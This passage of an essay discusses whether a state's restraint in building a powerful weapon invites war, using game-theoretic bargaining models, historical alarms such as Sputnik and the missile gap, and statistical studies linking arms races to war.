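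A state that is growing stronger can sometimes remove the danger of being attacked by limiting its own strength. Fearon points to an old practice in European diplomacy, in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too, so that they had less reason to attack it. Holding back a weapon could also give rivals less reason to attack.

### Who builds, and how fast

Now suppose that B is deciding whether to hold back a weapon that A could also build.

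If neither builds, the odds stay where they are and neither has a preventive motive. The two may still fight for other reasons.

If only A builds, B's restraint removes A's reason to attack, because B isn't getting stronger. But B now faces the situation in the top row of the table, so it may start a war even though it held back. B could also try something short of full-scale war, such as a raid on A's weapons plants.

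B may also give in. Suppose war would reduce B's payoff by 0.65 a year instead of 0.1, perhaps because A can already devastate its cities. Attacking is now worth only 0.5 in total. B does better by keeping the peace even if A takes the entire prize from next year, as long as A leaves B more than half of this year's prize. B then loses almost everything without a war. Thatcher called this outcome blackmail, and it is a stronger argument against one-sided restraint than the prediction of war.

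If both build at the same speed, the odds again stay the same and the preventive motive disappears, which is the best argument for matching a rival. Coe and Dalton agree that matching removes the commitment problem, but point out that higher spending on both sides makes peace more expensive, and so makes war more tempting as a way to stop paying. Powell finds that, if governments are patient, at least one side will prefer war when the two together spend more on deterrence than a war would destroy. If war permanently destroyed 10 per cent of their combined resources, for example, deterrence that used up 12 per cent every year would be too expensive to sustain. In 1953, Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship.

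Two states building the same weapon are unlikely to finish at the same time. Say A's weapon is ready next year, raising its chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.8, and B's is ready a year later, returning A's chance to 0.3. In this example, a temporary lead is no safer than a permanent one. During its year in front, A can expect 7 in total from attacking and at most 4.6 from letting B catch up, so A attacks. B can foresee this and has an even stronger reason to strike first. The race therefore creates two moments of danger, one before the first state finishes and one before the second does.

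The result depends on A being able to win before B's weapon is ready. If a few bombs cannot decide a war, as Bollfrass argued, a short lead barely changes the odds. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider such a war over AI unlikely, but think a state is more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one.

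### When striking first pays

An agreement to hold back can also fail if each side would do much better by attacking than by defending. Suppose the odds are even when both states attack together, but a state that strikes first wins with probability 0.65. If fighting loses each state 0.1 of the prize's value, each can expect 0.55 from a surprise attack. A deal would have to give each state at least 0.55 to keep both from attacking, and those shares add up to more than the whole prize. Both would still prefer an even split to war, but neither could trust the other to keep to it.

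Schelling's disarmed world could reach this point in a crisis. Powell treats the advantage of striking first as another power shift, because a state that negotiates instead of attacking gives its rival the chance to strike first.

Fearon doubts that the advantage of attacking is often large enough to make peace impossible. Even in July 1914, when European leaders overestimated that advantage, they did not conclude that peace was impossible. They had lived at peace with the same weapons for years. He thinks it more likely that such advantages narrow the range of possible deals and so make other disagreements harder to settle.

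### Not knowing whether a rival is building

All these calculations assume that each state can see what the other is doing. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, studied what happens when it can't. They noted that most large, rapid power shifts come from decisions to invest in arms, which the threat of attack can deter. Their model predicts peace when everyone can see the investment, because a state has no reason to start building a weapon if it knows its rival would attack before the weapon was ready. When the investment is hidden, a state may be tempted to build in secret and reveal the weapon only once it is finished. Its rival knows this, and may attack without conclusive evidence that a weapon is being built.

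With the earlier numbers, B might attack on little evidence. Suppose A now gets 0.3 of the prize and B gets 0.7, in line with the odds. If A is not building and B leaves it alone, B can expect 7 in total. If A is secretly building and will take 0.8 from next year, B can expect only 2.5. Attacking is worth 6 to B in either case, so B does better by attacking if it believes the chance that A is building is above about 22 per cent. If B attacked at 25 per cent, A would turn out not to be building three times out of four.

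A state that holds back therefore gains little safety if its rivals cannot check that it has. This gives even the state being inspected a reason to want inspections, since they can protect it from an attack based on a mistake.

### Do both sides want to hold back?

Whether agreed restraint can last also depends on which outcome each side most wants. Game theorists often describe the possibilities with two simple games. In the tables below, A's result comes first and B's second, and higher numbers are better.

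In a prisoner's dilemma, each state's favourite outcome is to have the weapon alone.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A builds | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each state does better by building whatever the other does, so both build and get 2, although both could have had 3.

The stag hunt takes its name from hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, but then the others go hungry. When two states are in a stag hunt, each most prefers that both hold back.

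| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A builds | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A state in this game should hold back if it expects the other to do so, and build if it doesn't.

The two games differ only in whether having the weapon alone is better than nobody having it. A government will probably see a prisoner's dilemma if it expects sole possession to bring a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to impose its will on all other states and keep doing so. It may see a stag hunt instead if it comes to believe that its rival would attack before the weapon was finished, that the rival would soon catch up, or that the technology is dangerous to whoever builds it. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions that might lead the United States to race for superintelligence also imply that the race would be extremely dangerous.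 Thatcher thought Europe was safer with nuclear weapons on both sides than on neither, so her position fits neither game.

Even in a stag hunt, a government that would prefer nobody to have the weapon can still build it out of fear that the other state will. If the numbers in the table measure how much each outcome matters, a state should hold back when it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. If being the only one without the weapon is catastrophic enough to be worth −5 instead of 1, the state needs to be more than 87.5 per cent sure.

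Talking seems unlikely to solve the stag hunt easily when two states are deciding whether to build, although Fearon, who discusses the game as a model of surprise attack, thinks it could. A state that has already decided to build still gains if its rival holds back, because it gets 3 instead of 2. It would therefore promise restraint whatever it planned to do, so its rival would learn very little from the promise and more from inspections.

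The prisoner's dilemma is harder, but players who meet repeatedly may still cooperate. Each can hold back as long as the other does and start building if the other cheats. Schelling's suggestion that former nuclear powers should promise to match any rearmament works this way. The strategy fails if the first act of cheating is decisive, because the victim has no chance to retaliate. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than face a shoot-out, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back.

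### What the models leave out

The calculations treat each state as a single person who weighs gains and losses for the whole country. But the leaders who choose war may gain from it while others suffer the losses. Powell shows how this can cause a war that neither country as a whole would want. Suppose a government has a 30 per cent chance of staying in power if it accepts a peaceful settlement, but 90 per cent if it wins a war. If it values power enough, it may fight even though the country would do better to settle. The same could apply to a leader who expects to lose office for holding back a weapon.

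The models also assume that both sides know the odds, or at least revise their estimates sensibly. Fearon doubted that they do. If leaders were rational, a rival's refusal to back down should sometimes persuade them that the rival is stronger than they thought, but he knew of no clear case of this in any international crisis. The odds are likely to be even harder to judge for a weapon that nobody has used.

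Even good estimates would not predict particular wars. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that chance partly determines whether a war breaks out. He compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

The models also leave out accidents. Wars in them begin only when a government decides to fight, so a false alarm like the ones in 1983 and 1995 can't start one. This omission makes building look safer than it is. By the preventive-war condition, a world where both sides build at the same speed is as safe as one where neither builds, because the odds of winning don't shift in either, even though only the first world has weapons that somebody could launch by mistake.

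## Does the fear of falling behind cause panic?

Bargaining models assume that governments judge a rival's strength calmly, but a government and its citizens may not do so when they believe they are falling behind.

### Public panic and official alarm

In *Panic* (2002), Clarke defines panic as fear that leads people to act extravagantly or unwisely. People who worry about a rival's missiles, or vote out the government over them, aren't panicking in this sense.

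Sociologists who study disasters find that crowds rarely panic. Panic usually requires a sudden threat to life in a confined space, such as a nightclub fire, where people think they can still escape but expect no help. A rival's weapons programme is a different kind of threat, because it develops over years and endangers a whole country.

People believe in mass panic much more often than it happens. The psychologist John Drury and his colleagues surveyed police officers, safety professionals, stewards at sports events and members of the public, and found that they generally believed in it. Students and the general public held this belief more strongly than the professionals, according to The Psychologist, although the professionals also recognised that emergency crowds often cooperate. A prediction that the public will panic if the country holds back a weapon may therefore sound plausible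 without being likely.

Even a few alarmed officials have the power to order weapons or start a war, and they may rely on secret reports that outsiders cannot check.

### The German atomic bomb

In April 1939 a secret conference in Berlin led Germany to start a uranium research programme and ban uranium exports. That month, the chemist Paul Harteck told the German War Office that a nuclear explosive would give the first country to use it "an unsurpassable advantage", according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office. German scientists had discovered fission, and NIST, the American standards institute, puts their lead over the American programme at two years.

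According to the Nuclear Museum, by late 1942 the Germans thought that an attempt to build a bomb would probably fail. They continued their research but never turned it into a large industrial programme. The leaders of the Manhattan Project, which was building the American bomb, did not know this and still feared a German bomb, partly because the physicist Werner Heisenberg was working for the Nazis.

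General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, set up the Alsos Mission to find out how far the Germans had got. Its scientists and intelligence officers followed the Allied armies into Europe and seized documents, materials and people. In November 1944 they found papers in Strasbourg that convinced the mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, that Germany had no atomic weapon and was far behind in reactor research. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes his later comment that this was eight months before the first American test.

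The fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first began with a real German lead and lasted about two years after Germany had given up on building one quickly. It could not cause public panic because both programmes were secret. American restraint did not cause the fear, since the United States was building as fast as it could. The fear was reasonable in 1939, when nobody could know who would win, and it gave the Manhattan Project its purpose. But the project continued after the discovery at Strasbourg that Germany had no bomb, and the United States used its bombs against Japan, which had none.

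### Sputnik

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite. Both superpowers had promised to launch one during an international science programme that ran until the end of 1958, but most Americans had expected their own country to be first.

Polls reported on NASA's website suggest that the launch of Sputnik surprised the public more than it terrified them. About half of the people questioned said they were surprised. In Washington and Chicago, 50 per cent thought the launch had damaged American prestige, but 60 per cent expected the United States to make the next big advance.

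But less than two weeks after Sputnik's launch, the US Information Agency, which monitored opinion abroad, reported "near-hysteria" in the United States and said it was making friendly countries more worried, according to NASA. The agency called its analysis informal, and its report may have reflected the mood of newspapers and politicians more than that of ordinary people. *The Soviet Sputniks and American Fears* attributes much of the crisis to the American media, but notes that some people took it very seriously. The historian Yanek Mieczkowski found little public panic, according to a review of his book in The Space Review.

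Concern did rise later in the year. The historian Roger Launius told Scientific American that the mood changed on 3 November, when the Soviet Union launched the much heavier Sputnik 2 with a dog on board. On 6 December the rocket meant to put the first American satellite into orbit exploded on live television.

The Soviets did lead in satellites, and the rockets that launched them could also carry warheads, but it was a mistake to conclude that the United States was suddenly in much greater danger. NASA records that President Eisenhower told reporters on 9 October that Sputnik posed "no additional threat to the United States". But Lyndon Johnson, the Senate Democratic leader, warned that the Soviets would soon be dropping bombs from space "like kids dropping rocks onto cars from freeway overpasses", according to History News Network.

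Of the three alarms, this one comes closest to being a reaction to restraint. Mieczkowski argues that Eisenhower deliberately gave the first satellite a low priority while he concentrated on missiles and reconnaissance satellites and tried to limit spending. The decision hurt him politically, although the country was still building a satellite and launched one in January 1958.

The alarm over Sputnik helped the Democrats, who used it against a popular president. Scientific American's *Sputnik Hype Launched One-Sided Space Race* (2007) describes how the outcry also helped scientists get the civilian space agency they wanted, which opened in October 1958.

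### The missile gap

American officials had already overestimated Soviet bombers. At a Moscow air show in 1955, the Soviet air force flew the same planes past foreign observers several times to make its fleet look larger. American intelligence then predicted 500 Soviet bombers by 1961, until CIA economists showed that the factories couldn't be producing nearly that many. The journalist Fred Kaplan said in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* that analysts then decided the Soviets must be building missiles instead, and kept the forecast at 500.

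The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957, shortly before Sputnik. In February 1959 its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that mass production had begun, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact. Officials feared that by about 1961 a surprise attack could destroy too many American bombers on the ground for the United States to retaliate in strength. They worried that the Soviet Union might then get its way by threats alone.

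*Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 2011) compares the forecasts American intelligence agencies issued in February 1960 with the number of launchers the Soviet Union actually had.

| Date | Actual launchers | Air Force forecast | Main forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

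The main forecast of Soviet ICBMs for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. The United States led in ICBMs by about ten to one. It had 42 by then, as well as 80 Polaris missiles on submarines, according to *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*.

The analysts went wrong because the Soviets kept testing their first ICBM, the SS-6, which suggested that they planned to deploy it widely. The Soviets had decided to build only a few and wait for a better missile. The SS-6 was huge, needed elaborate support facilities and could not be kept fuelled for long. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* notes that the Defense Department began presenting estimates of how many missiles the Soviets would probably build only in January 1960. Earlier forecasts had described how many they could build.

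Some evidence at the time cast doubt on the missile gap. A working group examined about 95 possible launch sites in 1960 and could confirm only one, the test range. The CIA analyst Roland Inlow calculated that a force of the forecast size might need as many as 500,000 construction workers, yet nobody could find signs of such an effort. The Air Force replied that American intelligence was missing the evidence, an argument that made the gap almost impossible to disprove. Kaplan recalled Air Force officers showing a photograph of a medieval tower in Siberia and suggesting that it might contain an ICBM.

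The forecasts also tended to match each service's interests. In 1960 the Army and Navy expected the Soviets to have 50 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961, while the CIA expected 150 and the Air Force 200, according to the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The Air Force would buy and operate the American ICBMs, so a large Soviet force strengthened its case for buying more. The Army had no ICBMs to buy. This doesn't prove that anyone was dishonest, and the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) attributes the crisis to how real Soviet advances in missiles and space flight affected analysts, politicians and the public.

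The Democrats benefited as well. John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. The National Park Service's *The Kennedy Administration and the First Minuteman Deployment* explains that Eisenhower had evidence against the gap from U-2 spy planes but could not publish it without revealing what American intelligence could see.

Better intelligence corrected the mistake. The United States got its first usable satellite photographs of the Soviet Union in August 1960. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for Britain and the United States, told his handlers that the gap was a hoax. Clearer photographs followed that summer. The new official estimate, in the U.S. State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), was 10 to 25 launchers at the time and 75 to 125 by mid-1963. The actual number in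 mid-1963 was 91. The Air Force had dissented again and predicted about 250.

### The build-up that followed

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, told reporters in early February 1961 that he saw no danger from a missile gap, according to Time's *Action in the E Ring*. The administration expanded its forces anyway. Kennedy's first additions included 150 Minuteman ICBMs and ten Polaris submarines on top of the 19 already planned. Preble (2004), in *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap*, says two extra requests to Congress raised the defence budget by more than 15 per cent.

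In September 1961, when the new estimate was ready, McNamara proposed increasing the total of ICBMs and Polaris missiles from 122 to 1,887 by 1967. The Air Force and Navy wanted 3,569. McNamara argued that nobody could predict Soviet decisions several years ahead, and he wanted enough missiles to survive a surprise attack and then strike Soviet military bases as well as cities. He rejected a force large enough to disarm the Soviet Union in a first strike, partly because it might provoke an arms race.

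Kennedy asked McNamara why the United States needed so many missiles. The historian Tim Naftali told an audience at the JFK Library that the answer was political, since nobody wanted to risk finding the country behind four years later. In December 1963 the budget director, Gordon, pointed out in *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9* that under expected conditions the United States could achieve "assured destruction", the ability to destroy Soviet industry and government in retaliation, without any Minuteman missiles. The country eventually settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

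The missile gap was a mistaken belief about a rival. American restraint did not cause that belief, since the first American ICBM became operational in September 1959, a few months before the first Soviet one. Correcting the belief did not undo the build-up, although some of the missiles would have been built without the scare.

### When the warning is right

British fears of the German air force in the 1930s had a much firmer basis. Winston Churchill, then out of office, warned that Germany would overtake Britain in the air. Stanley Baldwin, a senior minister, assured Parliament in November 1934 that Britain would keep its lead for at least another year. In May 1935, after Hitler claimed to have matched the British air force, Baldwin admitted he had been wrong about the pace of German building. Hitler was exaggerating, but Germany later built the larger air force.

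Alarm helped Britain prepare. The Air Ministry's fear of bombers led it to build radar stations, which were working by 1939, and the government ordered modern fighters. Both were essential when Germany attacked in 1940. Britain might have lost if it had dismissed the warnings because Hitler's claim was inflated. The bombing did not cause general panic, though British planners had expected it to break civilian morale and kill hundreds of thousands of people within weeks. About 60,000 British civilians died in the whole war.

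Officials can also underestimate a rival's progress. American experts thought a Soviet atomic bomb was unlikely before 1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, as Houghton describes in his history of American atomic intelligence. These examples support Kennedy's view that, when the evidence is unclear, a government should err on the side of security.

Whether that is good advice depends on how the government responds to its fear. Radar and fighters mainly protected Britain, and satellites let the United States see what it was facing. But hundreds of extra American missiles made the Soviet Union less safe.

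### From alarm to a crisis

None of the three American alarms produced mass panic or led directly to war. The missile gap is an especially useful test because conditions resembled those that could lead to preventive war. Many officials expected the balance to shift sharply against the United States by 1961, and American bombers were still far superior to Soviet ones. Yet the United States did not attack. Eisenhower doubted the forecasts, and even a successful attack might have killed millions of people.

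But the alarm did contribute to a dangerous crisis. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* says that belief in the missile gap raised tensions and helped lead to the deployment of American missiles in Europe, including 15 in Turkey. Khrushchev had boasted about his missiles because he knew he was behind and feared the Americans would exploit it. His boasts encouraged them to build more, which left him further behind.

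In October 1961 Kennedy had Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, describe American nuclear strength in a public speech. Reeves writes in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises* that Kennedy edited the speech line by line because he worried that other countries might believe his campaign claims that America was weak. Naftali argues that the speech pushed Khrushchev into challenging the United States around the world in 1962, which led to the Cuban Missile Crisis. Kennedy could have told Khrushchev privately that the Soviet bluff had failed, but Naftali found no sign that anyone in the administration suggested it. He doesn't claim to know whether a private message would have worked better.

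## Do arms races lead to war or prevent it?

The missile gap fed a crisis that stopped short of war, but other arms races have ended in fighting. The political scientist Huntington (1987) asked when an arms race leads to war and when it takes the place of one. He noted that states have always tried to keep the peace by being strong, but that races in which two states arm in direct response to each other are fairly recent. People often answer his question by pointing to the years before 1914 or to the 1930s.

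### 1914 and the 1930s

In 1914 Britain's foreign secretary, Edward Grey, said that the arms race had made war inevitable. The peacemakers of 1919 agreed with him and made disarmament an aim of the League of Nations, according to History News Network.

Much of the case for Grey's view rests on how Germany acted when it feared it was falling behind the Entente, the grouping of France, Russia and Britain. According to Military Strategy Magazine, people often attribute to this fear both Germany's promise of full support to Austria-Hungary in July 1914 and its attack on France in August. But the magazine argues that the arms race was itself an effect of how the great powers dealt with each other. They routinely used deterrence and threats to intimidate their rivals, and they needed weapons to do so. On this view, they would still have had plenty to fight over without an arms race.

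Many people concluded from the 1930s that Grey was wrong, and that war came because Britain, France and the United States had failed to outgun Germany, Italy and Japan. Hitler had indeed hoped that Britain and France would not rearm while Germany did. When the two countries began to rearm, they meant to build just enough to deter him and bring him to negotiate.

History News Network considers the usual lesson of the 1930s as crude as Grey's. By the summer of 1938, Hitler was frustrated because he thought he was losing the arms race, and he threatened Czechoslovakia. His generals warned that an attack could bring in Britain and France, and that Germany could not win such a war. British prime minister Neville Chamberlain flew to Germany three times, hoping that settling German grievances would also halt the race. After the Munich agreement that September, Germany's rivals armed even faster,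 and a year later Hitler went to war before his odds got any worse.

British and French rearmament did not create Hitler's ambitions, and without it he could have pursued them against weaker opponents. But it failed to deter him, and it probably affected when he attacked. In both 1914 and 1939, the state that attacked thought it was falling behind, so both cases fit the model of preventive war better than the claim that arms races lead to war or the claim that they prevent it.

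### Counting disputes

Two wars are too few to settle the question, so political scientists turned to larger samples. In *Arms Races and Escalation*, Wallace (1979) examined 99 serious disputes between major powers, in which at least one side had threatened to use force. He fitted a curve to each power's military spending to estimate how fast it was changing, then combined the two sides' rates into an index of arms racing. War followed 23 of the 28 disputes that came after an arms race (82 per cent), but only 3 of the other 71 (4 per cent).

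Morrow (1989), in *A Twist of Truth*, calls the idea behind this test the "tinderbox hypothesis": an arms race may make two rivals so tense that a small dispute starts a war, even if the race itself does not.

Wallace's figures did not hold up. His index could give a high score when only one side was arming quickly, and he never made it public, so other researchers couldn't reproduce it. He also divided disputes with many participants into pairs of states, so a war between three allies and two opponents would count as six wars. As a result, the two world wars supplied most of his evidence. One of his cases was the 1945 war between the Soviet Union and Japan, which began when a world war was already under way.

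Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, repeated the test on major-power disputes from 1816 to 1970. He treated each dispute as a single case and counted an arms race only if both sides' spending had grown quickly, on average, over a set period. In one of his tables, 3 of 13 disputes with an arms race escalated to war, compared with 9 of 73 without one. Another version of the count has 3 of 12 disputes with an arms race escalating, and about 77 per cent of the wars in that version had no arms race before them. He also found no link when he allowed for one-sided build-ups and for differences between the nineteenth and twentieth centuries.

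In samples this small, the definition of an arms race greatly affects the result. Morrow reports that Mike Horn, who reanalysed the same disputes in 1984, also required both sides to be arming but used different periods. War followed at most 9 of 15 six-year races and 6 of 13 twelve-year races. The share of arms races that ended in war therefore ranged from a quarter to 60 per cent, depending on the definition. Morrow concluded that disputes are more likely to become wars after an arms race, but far less likely than Wallace thought.

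### Why Diehl's table settles so little

In Diehl's data, 3 of the 13 cases with an arms race ended in war (23 per cent), compared with 9 of the 73 without one (12 per cent). The difference may be a mild warning about arms races, but it is based on only 12 wars.

| | Arms race | No arms race | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| No war | 10 | 64 | 74 |
| Total | 13 | 73 | 86 |

Of the 86 disputes, 12 became wars, or 14 per cent. If arms races made no difference, the same rate would have produced about 1.8 wars among the 13 disputes with an arms race. There were three, so the apparent effect amounts to about one extra war.

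Chance could easily produce that difference. If 13 disputes were picked at random from the 86, 12 of which became wars, the sample would include three or more wars about 26 per cent of the time. If diplomats had settled two of the three disputes that became wars after an arms race, the war rate after arms races would have been 8 per cent, slightly lower than the rate without them.

But the table doesn't show that arms races are harmless. With only 13 cases, the usual 95 per cent margin of error puts the underlying rate of war between about 5 and 54 per cent. Diehl's result is therefore consistent with arms races halving the danger or quadrupling it. The same percentages in a sample ten times as large would have been strong evidence of a link, because chance alone would produce so wide a gap only about once in a thousand tries.

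### Larger samples

Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried to resolve the disagreement by applying Diehl's and Horn's measures to different sets of disputes. She found a positive link between arms races and war whichever combination she used. In one test, she applied Diehl's definition to all militarized disputes between major states. War followed in 14 of the 53 disputes with an arms race and 17 of the 204 without one. If arms races made no difference, a gap that large would appear by chance about once in three thousand tries.

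Leaving out the disputed pairs from the world wars made little difference to her results. She also found that many of the arms races that Wallace and Diehl had counted as ending without war were followed within five years by war between the same countries. Counting these wars is reasonable, since an arms race can take years to lead to war. But a longer period will include more wars between any two hostile states, so the comparison is fair only if disputes without an arms race are also followed for five years.

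A re-analysis of newer data covers 2,324 confrontations between strategic rivals, meaning states that see each other as threatening competitors. It counts an arms race only if both sides had begun building up their arms before the confrontation and were still doing so when it started, and a war only if at least 1,000 people died. The measure of build-ups is still provisional. Because the data consist of pairs of states, a war with many participants counts several times, as it did for Wallace.

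| Disputes studied | War after an arms race | War without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace, major powers | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl, major powers | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, major powers, Diehl's measure | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Newer data, strategic rivals | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

In all of these studies except Wallace's, between a fifth and a quarter of disputes that followed an arms race became wars, compared with roughly a tenth of other disputes. In the larger samples, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

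But several later studies, including some of Sample's, suggest that arms races were linked to escalation before 1945 but not afterwards. One possible reason is that nuclear weapons made rivals more cautious. Another is that major powers have fought each other so rarely since 1945 that researchers have few wars to count. Most early work also left out smaller states, a gap that Sample tried to fill in *The Outcomes of Military Buildups* (2002).

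### Disputes that never happened

All these studies start with states that were already in a dispute. If arms races prevent disputes, the sample leaves out the disputes they prevented. This selection effect could be strong enough to reverse the conclusion. Suppose researchers observed 1,000 years of rivalry with an arms race and 1,000 years without one, and found the following.

| | With an arms race | Without one |
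|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 50 | 200 |
| Wars | 10 | 20 |
| Share of disputes that became wars | 20% | 10% |

In this invented example, arms races halve the number of wars because they prevent three-quarters of the disputes, even though each remaining dispute is twice as likely to become a war. Someone who looked only at disputes would see the doubled risk and conclude that arms races make war more likely.

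Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, tested whether arms races prevent conflict. They identified arms races between strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993 without regard to whether a dispute followed, so that races in which peace held would also count. Rivals had more disputes and more wars while they were racing, though they should have had fewer disputes if deterrence were the main effect. This is the best statistical evidence against the view that arms races keep the peace.

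In the same research, only 13 of the 79 wars between 1816 and 1992 followed an arms race, and the other 84 per cent began without one. A world without arms races could therefore still be very violent. This doesn't mean that arms races are safe, because they are uncommon and could account for few wars even if they often led to war.

In *Arms races and the opportunity for peace*, Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman (1988) argue on theoretical grounds that the absence of an arms race can sometimes lead to violence. They also think that empirical research is likely to be biased towards finding that deterrence works, which makes it more striking that Gibler and colleagues found the opposite.

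### Cause or symptom

States that are hostile to each other are more likely to buy weapons and to fight. War might therefore be more common after arms races even if the races have no effect on whether states fight.

For example, a hypothetical data set could contain 1,000 pairs of hostile states and 1,000 pairs of calm ones. Of the hostile pairs, 60 per cent have an arms race and 20 per cent go to war. Of the calm pairs, 10 per cent have an arms race and 2 per cent go to war. Within each group, racing makes no difference to the chance of war. Overall, 122 of the 700 pairs that race go to war (17 per cent), compared with 98 of the 1,300 that don't race (8 per cent). That gap is close to the one in the real data, but in this example stopping every arms race would not prevent any wars.

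Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) raised this objection to Sample's work in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*. They asked for tests that could show whether arms races lead to war directly, lead to it indirectly or merely accompany it. Such tests would have to consider several possible causes at once.

Gibler and colleagues used a statistical model that treats the outbreak of a dispute and its escalation to war as separate processes, to allow for hostility between the two states. They still found no sign that arms races deter. Researchers have also tested the "steps to war" theory, which the political scientist John Vasquez introduced in 1993. It holds that quarrels over territory create the underlying danger, and that policies such as alliances and arms races increase it by deepening mistrust and strengthening hardliners at home. The link between arms races and war remained after researchers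 allowed for alliances and rivalry.

An arms race may be more dangerous late in a rivalry than early in it. In 2011, Rider, Findley and Diehl studied rivalries from 1816 to 2000 and found that an arms race made war more likely in "locked-in" rivalries, where the two states had already been through many disputes. Sample disagreed the following year because, in her data, build-ups by both sides made escalation more likely whether or not the states were rivals.

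The disagreement affects what a government should do. Two states at the start of a rivalry can arm with less risk if races are dangerous only in long and bitter rivalries, though they may be less able to stop later. If races are dangerous everywhere, governments have more reason to avoid them from the beginning. Statistical controls cannot fully remove the doubt about hostility, because researchers can only infer how much leaders feared one another from signs such as earlier disputes, and leaders may have private reasons for fear that leave no such record.

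### Military spending since 1948

More recent research looks at military spending in general instead of arms races. Benmelech and Monteiro (2025), in *Military Spending and War*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, combined spending figures for 161 countries with a record of conflicts over 75 years. They included any armed conflict that involved a government and killed at least 25 people in battle in a year. Their basic equation was:

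conflict in year *t* + *h* = country effect + year effect + *γ* × log(spending in year *t*) + *β* × conflict in year *t* − 1 + error

Here *h* is the number of years after the spending, from 0 to 20, and *γ* measures how spending is related to conflict *h* years later. The country effect removes permanent differences between countries, such as having dangerous neighbours. The year effect removes worldwide changes, such as the end of the Cold War. The last conflict term is included because countries at war one year are often still at war the next.

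In the short run, *γ* was close to zero, so higher spending did not make conflict more likely in the same year or over the next two or three. In the longer run, higher spending was associated with slightly less conflict. On average, a country had a 26 per cent chance of being in a conflict in any given year. A 12 per cent increase in spending, the average size of an annual change, was associated with a fall of about 0.6 percentage points in that chance. A country that raised its spending by 12 per cent every year for ten years would more than triple it, but its chance of conflict would fall only from 26 to about 24 per cent.

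Spending had a larger effect on how deadly wars were. When the participants' combined spending rose by 12 per cent, annual battle deaths rose by 1.8 per cent. The country that spent more suffered fewer deaths, so higher spending mainly shifted the losses to its opponents.

Benmelech and Monteiro had no experiment or accidental change in military spending to isolate its effect on conflict, so they base their causal claim on the likely direction of the error. Governments buy weapons when they see a war coming, which should make spending look more dangerous than it is. Since spending was still associated with less conflict, they argue that it must reduce conflict at least as much as the association suggests. They also calculate that unmeasured factors would have to matter one and a half to two times as much as the measured ones to explain the result away.

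This argument works only if the errors are mainly in one direction, and they might not be. A government that becomes better at running its country may collect more tax, buy more weapons and face fewer rebellions, even if the weapons deter nobody. The paper's abstract says that higher spending "causes" a decrease in conflict between states, but its section on long-run effects says not to interpret those estimates as causal.

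The results are also less about rival states than the title suggests. Countries were fighting another state in only 3 per cent of the observations, and had a conflict inside their borders in 24 per cent. The fall was entirely in conflicts between governments and groups such as rebels, and mostly in ethnically divided societies. The main analysis showed no discernible effect on wars between states.

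A separate analysis examined the combined military spending of pairs of countries. Higher combined spending had no significant effect on direct wars between the two. It was associated with less conflict only when the count included indirect involvement, such as supporting the other country's enemies. By that measure, an 11 per cent increase in combined spending was associated with about a 5 per cent fall in the chance of conflict ten years later. The analysis covered at most 61 conflicts and left out pairs that had never been in conflict. When those pairs were included, the effect was no longer significant.

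The paper also adds the two countries' spending together, so the same rise in the total could mean that both states are racing or that one is building up while the other holds back. It is therefore weak evidence about arms races, though it suggests that ordinary increases in military budgets seldom lead quickly to war. It also gives little support to the idea that such increases do much to prevent war between states.

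One of its findings may reconcile it with the older studies. Among democracies, a 12 per cent increase in spending went with a 3.6 per cent fall in the long-run chance of conflict. Among autocracies, the estimated chance changed little and, if anything, rose slightly. Benmelech and Monteiro suggest that democracies are less likely to be arming for an attack. If they are right, the effect of arming depends partly on what a government wants the weapons for, which would fit the contrast between Chamberlain's Britain and Hitler's Germany.

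### Choices the figures don't compare

The dispute studies don't separate one-sided restraint from agreed restraint. They compare arms races with all other cases, including one-sided build-ups, friendly states with no reason to arm, and rivals limited by agreements such as the interwar naval treaties. So even if arms races make war more likely on average, one-sided restraint could still be more dangerous than racing. Diehl's check on one-sided build-ups comes closest to testing this, but it included only a dozen or so wars.

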